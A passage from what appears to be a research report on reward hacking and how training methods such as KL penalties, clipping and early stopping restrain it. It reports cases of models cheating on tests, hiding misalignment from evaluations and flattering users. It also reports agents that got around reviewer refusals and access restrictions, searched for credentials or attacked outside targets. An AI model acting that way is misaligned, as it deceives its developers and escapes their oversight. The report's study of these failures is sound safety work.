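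That percentage counts all monitored responses, most of which probably offered no useful way around a restriction. To infer how much reward the model gives up, we need the rate per opportunity. A rate of 0.01% would mean that the model took 10% of its opportunities if one response in 1,000 offered one, but only 0.1% if one in 10 did. Getting around a network restriction is also a different behavior from cheating on a test, so Opus 5's rate in use is not directly comparable with the rates for impossible coding tasks. And an ordinary user's request has no reward attached, so a model that ignores a shortcut there gives up no measured reward.

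### When cheating hides honest skill

The lost-reward formula uses the success rate of honest attempts, which is hard to measure for a model that cheats a lot. METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models independently, had this problem in June 2026 when it tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time.

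METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software setup. The estimated time horizon depended mostly on how METR treated those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
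| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

In a hypothetical example, a model attempts 100 long tasks. It solves 30 and fails 30 without cheating, and cheats on the other 40. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester discards those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The 50% threshold that defines the time horizon is in the middle of this range.

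Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a customer who wants the work done as specified, but it understates what the model could do if it worked honestly. Discarding the cheating attempts may leave an unrepresentative set of tasks, because Sol cheated so often on some of the most informative long tasks that METR had no honest attempts left to score.

METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the 11.3-hour figure roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. METR judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, but it based that judgment on the long-term trend and on other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared.

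Even a precise cheating rate on these tasks might be a poor guide to how often Sol cheats elsewhere. METR notes that prompts and exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) likewise treats an earlier METR report on cheating as a set of examples from particular tasks and setups, not an estimate of how common cheating is among leading models.

### Interpreting high, low and zero rates

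A high reward hacking rate shows that a policy can find an exploit and will use it under the test's conditions. Training that rewards exploits can produce a high rate. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 of Anthropic's real training environments that they knew were hackable. The model learned to hack, and in simulated security tests it also attacked outside systems to obtain an answer key. The version from before this training never did this.

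But a high rate can have other causes. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues) reports preliminary experiments in which training models on documents that discuss reward hacking without demonstrating it could raise or lower their hacking rates, depending on the documents. A model's hacking rate can therefore change without more training on a flawed reward.

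Low rates are harder to interpret, because either weak optimization or a better-designed reward can cause them. Beigi and colleagues observed both causes in one experiment. Early in training on the flawed tests, the model rarely hacked because it had not yet learned to. Around step 180, when about 40% of answers were hacks, they copied the model and trained the copy on the complete tests. Its hacking rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, though it still recognized and explained hacks almost as well as before. After 80 steps, they restored the flawed tests, and the copy's hacking rate climbed back to 25% in 22 steps. The original run had taken 164 steps to reach that rate.

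In other copies, Beigi and colleagues repaired only two of the three flaws and kept training. The copies switched to the remaining flaw, and 60 steps later, 49% to 61% of answers exploited it.

Changing the test environment can lower the measured rate of reward hacking without changing the model. Thaman made the benchmark's shortcuts harder to use by restricting file access and checking intermediate steps more strictly. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks completed correctly barely changed. In ImpossibleBench, hiding the tests from the models reduced successful cheating to nearly zero. Because the models had fewer ways to cheat, neither result shows that they had become less willing to do so.

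A model with a measured hacking rate of zero may still hack sometimes. Thaman's data are compatible with true rates of up to 1.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and both models used some exploits on the hard tasks. Those increases are too small to be statistically significant on their own, but none of the 13 models hacked less on the hard tasks. Thaman also treats all the reported rates as lower bounds, because the detection rules may miss new kinds of exploit.

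The test may also lack whatever triggers the behavior. Qi and colleagues trained a model to hack, and it appeared aligned in evaluations that had no obvious grader. They say the model is very hard to recognize as misaligned using ordinary behavioral tests. METR says it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer visible misdeeds, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

A low rate of reward hacking is good evidence of weak optimization only if the hack would have earned reward during training and the model already understood it. The model that Beigi and colleagues trained roughly met both conditions around step 124. It could explain about a third of the hacks they showed it, and the flawed tests would have rewarded each one, but it didn't start hacking frequently until about 40 steps later.

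## What keeps training short of the optimum

Some policies fall short of the highest reward because their developers limit training, for instance by penalizing changes from the starting model or ending a run early. Others fall short because training never finds the better behavior, or finds it but doesn't reinforce it. More compute or a stronger starting model is much more likely to overcome the second problem than the first.

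### How a KL penalty treats a rare exploit

Suppose an exploit is the only way to earn any reward on a task. It earns 1, every other answer earns 0, and the reference policy uses it with probability p, which is one in a million. By the formula for the regularized optimum derived earlier, the best policy uses the exploit with probability

p·e^(1/β) / (1 − p + p·e^(1/β))

| Penalty weight β | Exploit rate at the optimum |
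|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.2% |
| 0.08 | 21% |
| 0.07 | 62% |
| 0.06 | 95% |
| 0.05 | 99.8% |

When β is halved, the optimal policy goes from rarely using an exploit to using it almost every time. The rate passes 50% as β falls below 0.072, where 1/β equals log(1/p), which is 13.8 here. A developer who lowers β in small steps would get little warning before the exploit becomes common.

At the optimum, the penalty keeps an exploit from dominating only if the exploit's extra reward is less than β log(1/p). If ordinary answers earned 0.6 instead of 0, the exploit would add only 0.4, and it would dominate only if β fell below 0.029.

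Developers often use much smaller weights than these. The A*-PO experiments described earlier used β = 0.001. At that weight, the optimal policy would favor the exploit even if the reference policy used it only once in 10⁴⁰⁰ answers. If a policy trained with such a small penalty doesn't use a known exploit, the penalty is probably not the reason.

### High reward at almost no KL

In this example no answer can earn more than 1, so a policy can't earn much from answers it rarely gives. Some learned rewards, however, have no maximum. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) asked whether a KL penalty still helps when the errors in such a reward can be enormous. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

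How much a policy can raise its average reward at a given KL divergence from the reference depends on how quickly extreme rewards become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value t falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the reference's rewards are heavy-tailed, with a 1/t³ chance of exceeding t, and a policy matches the reference except that one answer in 1,000 has a reward above 1,000. Those answers add at least 1 to the average reward. The policy gives them a million times as often as the reference does, but they are still rare, so the KL is only about 0.001 × log(1,000,000), or 0.014 nats. If one answer in a million instead has a reward above a million, the average still rises by at least 1, and the KL is 500 times smaller.

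Kwa and colleagues prove that when rewards are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. If real usefulness is light-tailed, a policy that close to the reference can't be much more useful, so heavy-tailed errors in the reward can produce a huge reward and almost no improvement. With an exponential tail, raising the average reward by shifting probability to outputs above a reward threshold takes about 1 nat of KL, wherever the threshold is.

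The paper also shows that if usefulness and error are independent and both light-tailed, and usefulness has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the regularized optimum more and more useful.

To see which case applies, they examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed. They then searched for token sequences that this model scored extremely highly. A policy that used the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in average reward, at a KL of 13 nats. Both models are small, and no search can cover every possible sequence, but they found no sign of a catastrophe in the models tested.

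The theorem also shows only that such policies exist. Training might never find them, and other policies also get high reward. The effect can't occur when the reward has a maximum, as it does when a program marks answers right or wrong.

Light-tailed errors don't guarantee that the KL penalty is safe, because real errors probably depend on quality. Suppose a proxy is exact for very good and very bad answers but noisy for ordinary ones. The highest scores then go mostly to ordinary answers whose errors raise their scores, so quality stays ordinary however hard the policy optimizes. Kwa and colleagues suspect that some dependence of this kind explains the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues observed, and conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on flawed rewards has worked as well as it has.

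### Why many reasoning recipes drop the penalty

Most preference training still uses a KL penalty, but many developers have removed it when training models to reason. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that the penalty is meant to keep a policy near the answers on which a learned reward model is accurate. A program that checks answers doesn't become less accurate as the policy moves away from those answers, so they leave the penalty out. This also saves the memory and compute needed to run a copy of the reference policy, and may improve results.

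*DAPO* (2025) drops the penalty for a different reason: a model learning long chains of reasoning moves far from its starting point anyway. *Magistral* (2025), which describes the French company Mistral's reasoning models, makes the same point and adds that keeping the copy isn't worth the compute. *Gazal-R1* (2025) set the penalty's weight to zero for a medical model. By May 2026, the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a coding model, stated that large open systems "have converged on omitting this term". Exceptions include *Logic-RL* (2025), which kept it.

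The argument about checkers is convincing for mathematics problems with known answers, but weaker for code, where a program can pass the tests without working. Without a penalty for drifting from the reference, the optimal policy in the example above uses the exploit every time. Models drift far from the reference even with this penalty, but that is mainly evidence that the penalties were too weak to prevent it.

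Removing the penalty can also weaken abilities that the reward doesn't measure. *APO* (2025) trained models that handle both images and text. Models trained without the penalty learned faster and scored higher on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning, but did consistently worse on general benchmarks than models trained with it.

The usual KL penalty protects those abilities only partly, because it hardly penalizes the loss of answers that the reference often gives. If a policy always gives an answer that the reference gives half the time, its KL is only 0.69 nats, no matter how many other good answers it has lost. *ARMOR* (2026) attributes a trade-off in its experiments to this property, where penalties that kept training stable also made it stagnate.

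Other experiments disagree about whether the penalty stabilizes training at all.

- *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) trained a small Qwen model on answers from out-of-date versions of the policy. A weight of 0.001 did not prevent the run from collapsing, and it lowered the best accuracy.
- *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) found in a similar setting that two ways of calculating the penalty kept training stable. Two others did not, and neither did leaving the penalty out.
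- In *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025), only a weight of 1.0 helped to prevent catastrophic updates, and it reduced performance.
- In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), removing a penalty of 0.04 made GRPO collapse on tasks with rare rewards.

The last of these penalized movement away from the policy that had generated the latest answers, rather than from the original model. This kind of penalty makes each step smaller but doesn't limit how far the policy can move from the original model in total.

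### Clipped updates and entropy bonuses

PPO and GRPO limit each update by clipping. For each token, the method divides its new probability by its probability when the policy generated the answer. Training then maximizes

min(ratio × A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

The advantage A is how much better the answer did than expected. The function clip(…) replaces a ratio outside the range 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of that range. If A is positive, raising the ratio past 1 + ε no longer increases the objective, so the update stops pushing the ratio higher.

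The limit is proportional to a token's probability, so it restrains rare tokens most. With ε = 0.2, training stops raising the probability of a 1% token once it reaches 1.2%, whereas a 90% token can rise to 100% without reaching the limit. DAPO raised the upper limit, and *Gazal-R1* used 0.28, so that rare but useful reasoning steps could become common faster. A higher limit would also let rare steps in an exploit become common faster.

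Clipping slows training but does not change the optimum, because each new batch starts from the updated probabilities. If clipping strictly capped the growth of a token's probability at a factor of 1.2 per round, a token that started at one in a million could approach certainty after about 76 rounds, or about 56 with a factor of 1.28.

The main benefit of clipping is that it lets developers reuse answers from an older version of the policy. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), training a 1-billion-parameter model on such answers without clipping lowered accuracy by 4 to 6 points, and clipping eliminated the drop. But Zhang (2026) points out in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* that clipping also biases the update, so training may settle somewhere other than the optimum. This bias may partly explain why DAPO had a lower ceiling than CISPO in the early ScaleRL tests.

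An entropy bonus rewards the policy for spreading its probability more widely. It acts like a KL penalty whose reference policy picks every option equally often, so it moves the optimum. A bonus that is slightly too large can make the optimal policy mostly random. Suppose one of 100,000 possible tokens earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn nothing. The best policy picks the right token 99.98% of the time with a bonus weight of 0.05, but only 18% of the time with a weight of 0.1.

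### Stopping early

Developers can also keep a policy short of the optimum by stopping training early. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) shows when to stop if the proxy reward is imperfect.

One study tested small simulated tasks such as grids, mazes with a cliff, and trees. For each task, it blended a true reward with a random one to produce ten proxies at varying distances from the true reward. It defined optimization pressure as e^(−α), where α is the weight of an entropy bonus or, in a second version, the randomness of a policy that favors actions with higher long-term reward. As pressure rises from near 0 to 1, the policy moves from random behavior to the proxy's optimum. In 19.3% of 30,400 results, the true reward rose and later fell as pressure increased.

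Their geometric explanation treats each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps given less weight. The points for all possible policies fill a shape with flat faces. For each reward function, expected reward rises steadily in one direction through this shape. Training moves the policy roughly in the direction that raises the proxy reward fastest until it reaches a face, then moves it along that face. If the proxy's direction is less than 90° from the true reward's, the first stretch raises both rewards, but moving along the face may raise the proxy and lower the true reward.

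In an invented example, x is how much useful work an assistant does and y is how much it flatters the user, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The proxy is x + 0.3y, while the true reward is x − 0.2y.

| Stage | x | y | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Training reaches the edge | 1.00 | 0.65 | 1.20 | 0.87 |
| Proxy's optimum | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.30 | 0.80 |

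Once the assistant is doing as much work as it can, only flattery can raise the proxy reward further. Stopping at that point gives up 0.10 of proxy reward but avoids losing 0.07 of true reward.

Karwowski and colleagues turn this into a stopping rule. Training stops when the proxy reward gained per unit of movement falls below sin θ times its greatest possible value, where θ is the largest angle that might separate the proxy from the true reward. Below that threshold, the direction of movement is more than 90° − θ from the proxy's direction, so at least one possible true reward within θ of the proxy would be falling. In the example, θ is 28° and sin θ is 0.47. Moving along the edge gains proxy reward at only 29% of the greatest possible rate, so training stops when it reaches the edge.

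The rule prevented every decline in the experiments, but lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the task. The loss is this large because the rule is designed for the worst case. If the true reward in the example had been x + 0.9y, which is slightly closer to the proxy, more flattery would have increased it, and stopping at the edge would have left it 17% below the maximum.

To apply the rule to a chatbot, developers would have to estimate how often it takes each action in an enormous number of situations. They would also need a reliable value for θ, perhaps from expert judgments, and the guarantee fails if that value is too small. In practice, developers may stop training because the budget has run out or the score has flattened, but they can't tell from either whether the true reward has started to fall.

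### Answers that training never samples

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce behavior that the policy tries. If an exploit has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each sample, it has a 15% chance of appearing at least once in 160,000 samples and is almost certain to appear in 16 million. The training mixes for Mellum2 contain about 260,000 prompts each. Sampling 16 answers per prompt would produce 4.2 million samples, which would give the exploit a 98% chance of appearing if every prompt allowed it.

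A single success can have a large effect on training when successes are rare. GRPO calculates an answer's advantage by subtracting the average reward of the group of answers to that prompt and dividing by the group's standard deviation. A success has an advantage of 1 when half the answers in its group succeed, but 3.9 when it is the only success among 16. Liu, Chen and colleagues drop the division by the standard deviation in their version because it gives extra weight to very hard and very easy problems.

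If every answer in a group fails, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that problem. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* shows how much this can depend on the prompt. The untrained model solved 0.08% of school mathematics problems when given only the question, and 18.3% when the prompt included three examples. If every problem had the average success rate, 0.6% of groups of eight would contain a success without the examples, and 80% would with them. Training worked with the examples, but without them almost no group provided anything to learn from, even though the network and the best possible score were the same in both cases.

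In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) collected mathematics problems that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had failed in all 128 attempts. Adding an entropy bonus to training barely increased the number it could solve, and the model's choices became more and more random. Loosening the clipping limit had much the same result. Rewarding the model for at least one success in several attempts didn't help either, because it still had to succeed once to earn the reward.

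Adding easier problems slowed progress on the hard ones, while training kept improving the answers that already earned reward. Qu and colleagues call this ray interference. In a test with two problems, an unrelated easy problem greatly delayed learning on the hard one.

The paper's own method, POPE, prompts the model with the opening of a human-written solution and an instruction to continue from there. It uses the shortest opening that produces at least one success. The model trains on equal numbers of problems with and without this help, but is never trained to copy the human text. The table shows how often the trained models solved the hard problems without help.

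| Training problems | Correct on one attempt | With POPE | Solved within 16 attempts | With POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 hard | 13.6% | 15.5% | 32.9% | 42.5% |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | 8.2% | 14.3% | 23.8% | 38.9% |
| 256 hard, 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 14.0% | 25.1% | 36.4% |

Before training, the model solved 0.6% of problems on one attempt. Training it to imitate full human solutions raised this only to 2.0%. The skill seems to transfer because the model restates the opening steps in its own reasoning, and so learns to succeed from points it can reach alone. When Qu and colleagues told it not to restate those steps, it did better with help but worse without it.

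POPE's best result was measured on the problems the model had trained on, and it is still about 85 points short of full reward. Standard methods fell further short because they lacked successes to learn from. Giving the model the first few lines of a solution produced some. If the training data describes an exploit, that description might help a model find the exploit in the same way.

### How the best answer can become rarer

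A policy can also lose an answer that it often gave at the start. Suppose the best answer earns a reward of 1 and has a probability of 10%, the second-best earns 0.95 and has 60%, and a bad answer earns 0 and has 30%. The simplest form of reinforcement learning changes each answer's logit in proportion to its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. The second-best answer therefore gets a bigger boost than the best one, because it is more common. After one step with a learning rate of 1, the average reward rises from 0.67 to 0.73, but the best answer's probability falls to 9.8%.

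*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that this decline, which it calls coverage collapse, can be exponentially large. In its example, the starting model needs at most six samples on average to produce a best answer. As training proceeds, the reward rises at every step, but that answer becomes so rare that learning almost stops. The method recovers only after exponentially many steps. The proof assumes exact updates, so more samples would not help.

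A KL penalty toward the starting model doesn't prevent the collapse. The penalty must be weak for the policy to get near full reward, and a weak penalty starts to pull the policy back only when the best answer is already extremely rare. Huang and colleagues instead use a strong penalty but repeatedly reset the reference model to the latest policy. They prove that, for a simplified kind of network, this reaches a near-optimal policy, and that the effort required depends on how often the starting model gives a best answer. *A Comedy of Estimators* likewise notes that regular resets can close the performance gap between training with and without a penalty.

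Resets also remove most of the penalty's protection against exploits. If each stage reaches its own optimum, two stages at β = 0.1 give the same policy as one stage at β = 0.05. The one-in-a-million exploit would then make up 2.2% of answers after the first stage and 99.8% after the second.

### Repairing the reward

When developers notice unwanted behavior, they can change the reward and continue or restart training. Mellum2's developers saw that the model was putting unwanted reasoning in its answers in an early run, and added a penalty to encourage concise answers. Public reports rarely describe such changes, so it is hard to know how common they are.

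Fixing a flaw in the reward changes the optimum. Suppose a policy has reached the regularized optimum at β = 0.05 in the first example and uses the exploit 99.8% of the time. If the developers then fix the flaw so that the exploit earns nothing, the reference policy becomes the best policy. The trained policy hasn't changed, but its optimality gap rises from zero to 0.69 because it incurs a KL penalty for behavior that no longer earns reward. A large gap can therefore mean that the reward changed recently.

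Partial repairs are risky when the penalty coefficient β is small. If the new checker misses the exploit one time in ten, the exploit earns 0.1 on average. The optimal policy almost never uses it when β is 0.05, but still uses it almost every time when β is 0.001. Training can also shift to an unrepaired flaw, as it did when Beigi and colleagues repaired two of three flaws. Karwowski and colleagues suggest using their stopping rule to decide when developers need more information about the true reward to refine the proxy before training continues.

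### Which restraints are choices

| Restraint | Moves the optimum | Main cause | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Yes | Choice | A smaller weight, or resets |
| Entropy bonus | Yes | Choice | A smaller weight |
| Reward repair | Yes | Choice | A new or unnoticed flaw |
| Clipping | No | Choice | More updates |
| Early stopping | No | Choice or cost | A longer run |
| Too few samples | No | Weakness | More samples, hints or a better starting model |
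| Interference and coverage collapse | No | Weakness | Better training methods |

Restraints that change the optimum itself hold up best as compute increases, because more training on the same objective only brings the policy closer to an optimum that already includes them. Developers can still remove these restraints, as many did with the KL penalty in reasoning models. Early stopping is less reliable when developers stop to save money, because they would train for longer if compute were cheaper.

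A penalty can become less effective as models become more capable, even if its coefficient β stays the same. Suppose a stronger starting model produces the exploit once in 10,000 answers instead of once in a million. Training would then need about 10,000 samples to encounter it, rather than a million. With β still at 0.1, the exploit's share of answers at the regularized optimum would rise from 2.2% to 69%.

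## Whether stronger successors will lose the slack

A chatbot may have good habits that its reward never measured, such as explaining its reasoning clearly or leaving a user's unrelated files alone. A successor trained harder on a similar reward could lose these habits. The mathematics behind this worry is sound, but it describes the result of optimizing a fixed reward without limit. In practice, models can lose such habits much earlier, and developers keep changing the reward.

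### The argument in three steps

Suppose a coding assistant has an hour for each task and wastes 20 minutes of it. It could use that time to pass more tests without making its code less readable. Once it wastes no time, passing more tests means spending less time on readability. It has then reached the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where improving one thing makes another worse. Slack is how much a policy can still improve before it reaches the frontier.

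The argument that successors will lose this slack goes as follows:

1. Today's policies are inside the frontier, so training can raise the reward without harming anything the reward omits.
2. Stronger optimization uses up this room and brings policies to the frontier.
3. At the frontier, more reward has to come at the expense of something else, and nothing in the reward protects what it omits.

### A theorem about incomplete objectives

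*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a version of the last step. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and gains utility whenever any of them rises. The AI system's proxy reward depends on only some of these attributes. Raising any attribute uses up part of what a shared constraint allows.

Their example is a content recommendation system. Utility is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four can total at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality. The table adds invented starting values and assumes that no attribute can fall below zero.

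| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 16 |
| Reaches the frontier | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Past that point | 6 | 6 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| Near the proxy's optimum | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Proxy's optimum | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The squares add up to 68 at the start, which is below the limit, so the system can raise both rewarded attributes to 5 without lowering the other two. After that, every gain lowers diversity and well-being. Raising the proxy from 10 to 12 reduces utility by only 0.5, but going from 12 to 14 reduces it by 3.5, and the last 1% of proxy reward reduces it by another 1.9. The slack runs out when the proxy is still 4.1 below its maximum, so a large optimality gap doesn't show that any slack is left.

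Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum, because lowering one that was any higher would make room to raise a rewarded attribute. They also prove that utility eventually falls below any chosen level if two conditions hold. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it impossible or undesirable, which tends to be true when each attribute has diminishing returns. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough for the loss to outweigh the gains. In the table, the floor at zero keeps omitted attributes from falling that far.

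The proof also assumes that nobody changes the proxy and that the system eventually maximizes it. The theorem describes this end state but gives no estimate of how soon a real training run would reach it.

Even a small error in the reward can make the optimal policy fail at the real goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies proxies that give a little reward for a step on the way to that goal. Suppose the goal earns 100 but an agent can reach it only once in 1,000 steps, for an average of 0.1 per step. If the proxy also gives 5 for every step spent in an intermediate state that is useful only for reaching the goal, the best policy under the proxy stays in that state and never reaches the goal. A weaker policy that hasn't learned to stay there might keep pursuing the goal, which is the accidental good behavior that the slack argument describes.

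### Few proxies are safe to raise everywhere

Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when raising a proxy can never lower the true reward. They call a proxy hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward.

In one of their examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each clean room equally. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. A proxy that rewards both the attic and the bedroom is not hackable if the robot follows a fixed list of rooms, because no list has a higher proxy score than another but a lower true score.

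This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, and another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time. The first gets more proxy reward (1 compared with 0.9) but less true reward (1 compared with 1.9).

Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If random policies are allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. This remains true even when only policies close to the proxy's optimum are considered. Language models normally sample their words from a distribution, so they are random policies.

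For the slack argument, this means that no region of policies is guaranteed safe, either near the optimum or far from it. But the definition counts a proxy as hackable even if the loss of true reward is negligible, or if training would never move between the two policies. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their proofs cover only tasks with a finite number of states and actions.

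### Losing omitted values before the slack runs out

The first step of the argument assumes that a policy with slack will use it up before sacrificing anything. Ordinary training doesn't ensure this. In the recommender example, an update could raise revenue from 3 to 4 while well-being falls from 5 to 2. The proxy rises from 6 to 7, utility falls from 16 to 14, and the system ends up further inside the frontier.

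Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that in the worst case, a system could destroy a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy. To get a more useful result, they have to assume an efficient system, one that lowers omitted attributes only when doing so helps raise rewarded ones. Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee such efficiency, because it reinforces whatever the policy did when it scored well, including waste.

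The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 is a real case of a model losing the slack early. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI released the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company said that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* adds that the chatbot's memory feature made the effect stronger. OpenAI's usual evaluations and small user trials showed no problem. Some expert testers had concerns about the model's style, but the company had no specific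 test for sycophancy and released the update because its other results were good.

Nobody has shown that GPT-4o was near the optimum of its reward. OpenAI's explanation is that the mix of rewards changed and training then moved the model in a worse direction, which doesn't require stronger optimization. The main reward had been protecting honest disagreement with users, so that behavior hadn't depended on slack either. The episode therefore supports the general worry about incomplete rewards, but it undermines the idea that weak optimization protects values the reward omits.

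### The training optimum and the real frontier

The second step assumes that a policy that gets closer to the training optimum also gets closer to the frontier of real outcomes. This can fail, most obviously when a reward has a ceiling. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that more of a rewarded attribute always raises the proxy. But if a coding reward depends only on passing the tests, readable and unreadable programs that pass earn the same reward, so a model at the optimum can still write readable code.

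That protection is limited. On tasks too hard for the model to pass every time, anything that takes effort away from passing can lower the reward. A penalty for long answers would have a similar effect. And when readable and less readable code earn the same reward, training doesn't favor the readable version, so readability could still disappear by accident.

The frontier also expands as systems become more capable. Suppose a successor could double the limit in the recommender example from 100 to 200. At the proxy's new optimum, revenue and engagement quality would both be 10, and utility would be 20, compared with 16 for the original system. Diversity and well-being would still be zero. A stronger successor could therefore be more useful overall while losing everything its reward omits, at least if those losses are bounded.

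### Reward shapes a policy without becoming its goal

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, objects to a different assumption in the argument. Training uses reward to adjust a policy, but the policy need not represent the reward or try to increase it. High reward in training therefore isn't enough to predict what the policy will do in situations that training didn't cover.

A model that learned to double-check its work because checking earned reward on mathematics problems might or might not keep the habit when it gives medical advice, where nothing rewards it. Either outcome is compatible with a perfect score in mathematics. If Turner is right, reaching the training optimum does not make a model maximize reward in every real situation, so the trade-offs in the theorem need not follow.

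The objection is only partly reassuring, because good habits can also fail to carry over. Pachocki (2026) discusses an example in *An Alien Mind*, the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents followed a rule against manipulating people, but they took other actions outside their assigned task that went against the spirit of values they had learned in other settings.

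Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also doubts that good habits will survive much heavier training. Developers can use pretraining data to give a model generally well-meaning patterns of thought. But if they then train it hard enough on very difficult objectives, he writes, it can learn motivated reasoning, bending those thoughts to justify whatever achieves the goal. He thinks this probably happened in recent security incidents involving another company's model. This is an informed opinion with one tentative example, but it describes how a value could fade under optimization even if the model never makes reward its goal.

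### What happens as capability grows

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested the effect of capability directly. The researchers built four simulated environments with flawed rewards and varied the agents' network size, action precision, observation noise and training time. More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward. In some cases, behavior changed abruptly once capability passed a threshold, and the true reward dropped sharply.

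Skalse and colleagues count reward hacking in five of the nine settings that Pan and colleagues tried, so a flawed reward did not always cause harm. The agents were also small, dated from 2022, and were trained on rewards that the researchers had deliberately made flawed. The abrupt changes are the most relevant finding for successors, because they mean a stronger model may go wrong without warning even if weaker ones behaved well.

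Later evidence from language models is mixed. Gao and colleagues found little sign that the larger of two policies exploited its proxy faster. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues reported that agents found more complex and less detectable hacks as OpenAI scaled up reinforcement learning, but they called this observation anecdotal.

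Developers usually improve the reward at the same time as they make models more capable, so comparisons between released models can show whether the two changes together have made behavior worse, but not the effect of capability alone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has the most detailed recent comparison, between Astra and its less capable predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The first three rows below are for maximum reasoning effort.

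| Behavior in OpenAI's tests | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around an automatic reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted shortcut during very hard hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Unintended harmful outcomes in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Serious misbehavior flags on 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |

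Astra solved the hacking tasks legitimately only 1.3% of the time, so the planted shortcut could have raised its score a lot if only captured flags counted. OpenAI says it did not build training environments to target this test, but penalized cheating and unauthorized actions in other tasks. If those penalties explain the result, the training objective included a value that simpler rewards omit, and more training strengthened that value.

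This is the best evidence against the slack argument as a forecast. It is consistent with the lower hacking rates of some recent Claude models, especially when testers told them not to hack.

Some results are less reassuring. Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put Astra in simulated hacking challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, but only 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly.

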